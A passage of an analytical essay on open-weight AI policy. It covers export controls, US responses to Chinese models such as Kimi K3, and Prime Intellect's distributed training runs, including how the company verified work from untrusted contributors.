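*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reproduces Amodei's first response to DeepSeek, a January 2025 essay calling for tighter limits on chip sales. He expected AI smarter than nearly all people to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to cost tens of billions of dollars to train. He thought whoever had enough chips could build it, so he wanted to keep chips from China and secure an American lead. In his view, DeepSeek's success didn't show that the controls had failed, because a shortage of chips still held the company back.

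Amodei's greatest fear in his 2026 statement is a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Weisser's argument doesn't answer this objection, because publishing more Western models would do nothing to stop China from building such a model.

Shao and Graylin argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient and to publish their weights. Their argument has some merit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that open weights let Moonshot use computing power that other companies have paid for. But Chinese companies are short of computing power. In a remark that Fist quoted to Congress, DeepSeek's founder said the company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3.

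Both sides may be right, since the controls could slow Chinese labs down and also give them a reason to publish. If so, Chinese companies might publish less once they have enough chips of their own, which strengthens the case for a second source.

Lambert supported controls on computing power but not on weights, because running powerful models takes so many chips that the weights alone are of limited use. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise argues that such controls can still work at the right points, even though developers lose control of a model when they publish it.

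Weisser took no position on chip controls in the published accounts of his 2025 interviews and the 2026 panel. Someone who opposes control by "one nation", as he does, should be uneasy about a policy designed to keep one nation ahead, but could still support it to keep the strongest AI from an authoritarian government.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 led the US government to consider these questions again. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, officials were considering procurement restrictions, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed by ChinaTechNews.com in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several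 Chinese labs to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open weights more broadly. He thought K3 was a very good model, but wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". If the worry is that nobody could earn back the cost of training, Chan has a partial answer, which is that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 after others start hosting it. But it will have to compete on price with hosts that didn't pay to train the model. No one has yet shown that this income can pay for one frontier model after another.

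Most of the industry publicly opposed restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter and opposed a ban in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). More than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Ball's employer, which Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists as a later signer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

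On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press accounts, that the plan leaves out American open-weight models. The plan asks developers to voluntarily submit closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Exempting open models is backwards for preventing misuse, because they are the only kind that nobody can recall after release. The exemption may matter little while American open models are behind the frontier, and officials could end it if one made a breakthrough. But it will become harder to justify as Western open models improve.

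The government has not made open models a priority either. Later that month the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies that included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI, as Stan noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou described an approach that relied instead on procurement bans, technical defenses and competition from American open models. Those models have to be strong because DeepSeek's are close to the American frontier on some measures: in August, Shao and Graylin put its updated V4 Flash one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a widely used index of model ability, at a 60% lower cost per task.

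## Can distributed training supply those models?

Prime Intellect has tested distributed training at large scale twice. It trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch on machines across three continents, then made INTELLECT-2 by using outside contributors' machines to improve an existing model. Its next model, INTELLECT-3, was much stronger than either, but the company trained it in a single cluster.

### Why reinforcement learning suits distant machines

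When many chips pre-train a model together, each processes its own share of the text and computes how the weights should change. The chips then average their changes before any of them starts the next step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, calculated in its 2025 newsletter *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

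Prime Intellect argued the day after R1's release that reinforcement learning spends most of its time on rollouts, which each machine can generate without exchanging anything with the others. When the company trained INTELLECT-MATH, each step used four answers to each of 256 questions, or 1,024 rollouts, and took more than ten minutes.

INTELLECT-MATH has 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. If every machine needs a fresh copy of the model after each step, a connection of 1 gigabit per second would deliver it in 112 seconds. That is less than a fifth of a ten-minute step, but about 11 times as long as a ten-second step in pre-training.

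This example makes distributed training look easier than it is. With more chips, the rollouts would finish sooner but the transfer would take just as long. Bigger models take longer to send, and machines that download at the same time have to share the sender's connection. Somebody also has to check work that comes from strangers. The example also covers only the rollouts. The chips that update the weights still have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place.

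Prime Intellect concluded that there was "no inherent disadvantage to a distributed training setup". It added that training a frontier model this way would require good enough datasets, enough volunteered chips and frontier labs' knowledge. Those conditions have turned out to matter more than the network connections.

### Pre-training across three continents

The company had already shown that pre-training, the harder case, can work over the internet on a small scale. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a model with 10 billion parameters that they trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days. They used DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The sites then compute:

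average change = the sum over all sites of (shared starting weights − that site's new weights) ÷ number of sites

They use this average to update the shared weights and continue training from there. Exchanging data once every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts it by another factor of four.

Thirty contributors supplied machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, though at most 14 machines took part at once. *The Economist*'s *I can do it with a distributed heart* (2025) put the price of each machine at $600,000. An exchange between continents typically took 469 seconds, so the chips spent 83% of their time training. Within the United States it took 103 seconds, and the chips spent 96% of their time training. Machines could join and leave during training, but when four of twelve dropped out together, the team had to return to a saved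 copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 itself was weak. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on the same amount of text. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on twice as much, scored 45.3%. Fine-tuning raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9%, a little above the chat version of that Llama 2 model, but Llama 2 was more than a year old by then. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 roughly level with a Qwen coding model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

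DeepSeek released V3 about a month after the INTELLECT-1 run ended. Training V3 took about 55 times as much computation, by the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token. Prime Intellect lost at most 17% of its chips' time to the distance between machines, which is small compared with the 55-fold difference in computation.

### Rollouts from strangers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) put the January argument into practice by further training QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on math and coding problems. Contributors' machines generated the rollouts, a trusted central cluster updated the weights, and relay servers sent out the new version. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, so most of the work was distributed, but control over the model remained centralized.

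In this run, sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, and the central cluster needed about 22 minutes for a step. The transfer therefore took nearly two-thirds of a step, compared with a fifth in the worked example. The team hid this delay by letting contributors keep working with weights that were two or more steps old. In an earlier trial with a much smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm.

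Contributors could also cheat. Someone might save money by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. The main defense is a method called TOPLOC:

1. As the model writes, the contributor's machine records a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations every 32 tokens.
2. A trusted validator feeds the finished text through the correct model and compares the results. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because a model can read a whole passage at once but has to write it token by token.
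3. The validator checks only a random sample, so contributors never know which answers it will examine.
4. A contributor who submits bad work pays a penalty and has to leave the pool.

Other checks address the remaining ways to cheat. A formula determines which problems each contributor gets, and an answer can stop early only where the model assigned stopping a probability of at least 10%. Rewards look less secure, because contributors' machines ran the tests on the model's code and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe on the reported scores is that they fall within a permitted range. A dishonest contributor might have been able to pass off a wrong answer as correct.

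Making the fingerprints slowed the machines by about 1%. TBPN Digest contrasts that with cryptographic proofs, which add one to ten times as much computation as the original work. The 1% excludes the validators' own work, but they usually finished within a minute, so checking strangers' rollouts seems practical.

The gains over QwQ were small:

| | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
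| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 78.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the improvement on the 2024 contest amounts to less than one problem. INTELLECT-2 roughly matches R1 in mathematics and beats it in programming, but QwQ already did both before Prime Intellect trained it further. The team also tried to teach the model to think for a length the user chooses, but it didn't learn to do so reliably. Jaghouar and colleagues say that further gains were hard to find because QwQ had already had so much reinforcement learning, and that a better base model or better data would probably help.

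According to a machine-written summary from TBPN Digest, the INTELLECT-2 run cost roughly $100,000 in computing power, and Weisser presented it as a proof of concept. The summary is the only source for the cost. The run worked as a proof of concept, since contributors' machines joined and left over two weeks without ruining the training. It didn't show that the method can produce a better model than a company could train in one place.

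### One cluster for INTELLECT-3

The company trained its next model in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which Weisser co-authored, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The team started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it for two months on a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200s. If every chip ran throughout, that comes to about 737,000 chip-hours, roughly a quarter of the total for V3's final training run.

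| | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek V3.2 | OpenAI GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.3 | 61.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 84.6 | 67.1 |

The comparison with GLM-4.5-Air is the most informative, because Z.ai made that model from the same base. INTELLECT-3 scores higher on all six tests, which is strong evidence that Prime Intellect knows how to do this kind of training. DeepSeek's V3.2 is more than six times as large as INTELLECT-3, which beats it in contest mathematics but trails it on the other tests.

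The size of the model suggests one reason for using a single cluster. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 212 gigabytes. Sending them over the 1-gigabit connection from the worked example would take 28 minutes, longer than the roughly 25 minutes a training step took. The cluster's 400-gigabit links could send them in about four seconds. Senghaas and colleagues relied on that speed to switch their machines to new weights partway through generating an answer. Without these mid-answer updates, a step took more than twice as long.

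A contributor would also have needed more memory than a single H200 has. In May, Weisser had expected the next run to include gaming cards, according to TBPN Digest. One way around the memory limit is to split a model between several machines, as Prime Intellect did for SYNTHETIC-2, another project to generate training data on contributors' machines. INTELLECT-3's coding problems draw heavily on that data. A distributed version of INTELLECT-3 was probably possible, since its training could tolerate rollouts up to eight steps old, but it would have been slower and more trouble, and the company had a cluster.

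### Building on Chinese models

INTELLECT-1 is the only one of the three that Prime Intellect pre-trained itself. The other two started from Chinese models by Alibaba and Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 was also trained on millions of worked examples, many containing reasoning generated by an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. So far, distributed training has produced one small Western base model and a slightly improved version of a Chinese model.

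The best reply is that open weights are meant to be built on. Alibaba released QwQ-32B under the Apache 2 license (Willison, *QwQ-32B*), which allows anyone to modify and sell the model. Repeating the pre-training would have cost a great deal and taught Prime Intellect little. DeepSeek has also borrowed from Western labs, building two of its distilled models on Meta's Llama. Much of the R1 reasoning in INTELLECT-3's training data came from a collection that Nvidia published.

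That is a good defense of INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 as products, but it doesn't make them a second source. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, Prime Intellect could keep training the models it already has, but an old base model would hold it back more each year.

Weisser seems to see the problem. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect's Intellect-3* (2025) summarizes a December 2025 interview. Its full title claims a match with closed models, but every model in the comparison above has open weights. According to the summary, Prime Intellect wants to serve governments and large companies that won't depend on Chinese open models or closed American ones, and very few Western companies can do everything from collecting data to the final training. Those customers have an obvious reason to turn down INTELLECT-3.

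According to the same summary, Prime Intellect was helping "RCI", probably a mishearing of Arcee, release a small base model, and 2,000 H100s were being prepared for a much larger one. That fits Arcee's later account of its 400-billion-parameter model. Western base models of a useful size may therefore come from companies that Prime Intellect helps rather than from volunteers' machines.

### A thousand times less computing power

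In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models pre-trained over the internet, including INTELLECT-1, had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close around the middle of 2031.

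Epoch AI doesn't think the connections between sites will be the limit, because developers have barely begun to combine the known ways of reducing traffic. Going from one site to eight does reduce quality, by about as much as losing a third of the computing power. The harder problem is finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but GPT-4 was released in 2023.

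Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, and Jaghouar and colleagues cited it in their report on INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build a site that could train a frontier model. But Bitcoin pays its miners automatically. People who contribute chips to an open model earn money only if somebody pays for the model, which is hard to arrange when anyone can download it for free.

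Many proposals for regulating AI depend on this gap. Frontier training now needs enormous data centers owned by a few companies, so governments can find the data centers and regulate the companies. Thousands of small machines in different countries would be much harder to track. When Prime Intellect launched the INTELLECT-2 run in April 2025, Clark (2025) wrote that "loose federations of organizations" might become a new kind of AI developer if models trained this way turned out to be good and economically valuable. INTELLECT-2 was not good enough, or different enough from QwQ, to make that happen.

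Epoch AI's estimate should reassure regulators only about models trained from scratch. A group that starts with a powerful open model can skip pre-training, and INTELLECT-2 showed that scattered machines can do most of the reinforcement learning. Monitoring computing power will therefore become less effective as open base models improve, even if distributed pre-training never catches up with centralized pre-training.

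### What Prime Intellect trains and sells in 2026

By 2026 Prime Intellect's main business was helping other companies train models. In its funding announcement, carried by Intel Capital, the company claims more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. It rents out chips and sells what customers need for reinforcement learning: training software, automatically scored tasks, "sandboxes" where a model can run code safely, and hosting for the finished model.

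One customer, the finance company Ramp, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect says the model beat Anthropic's Opus at this task and ran 27% faster than Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The claim is plausible for such a narrow task, and the model is a more convincing use of reinforcement learning than INTELLECT-2 was.

The company still says it trains "open frontier models", and it has been working on models that manage their own memory and hand parts of a long task to other agents. But it now plans "ever-larger compute clusters", and the announcement doesn't mention pooling contributors' machines. In January 2025 the company argued that reinforcement learning would let many machines train one model. It now argues that the technique lets many companies train their own models, which also spreads control over AI but doesn't require distributed training.

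In August 2026 Prime Intellect also launched Prime Agent, a program that uses language models to write software. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) reported more than 300,000 downloads by 9 October in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*. They had just used Prime Agent to rewrite its own code in two weeks, with over 2,000 agents and more than 10,000 of the company's sandboxes. The agents used more than 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model running on Prime Intellect's hosting service.
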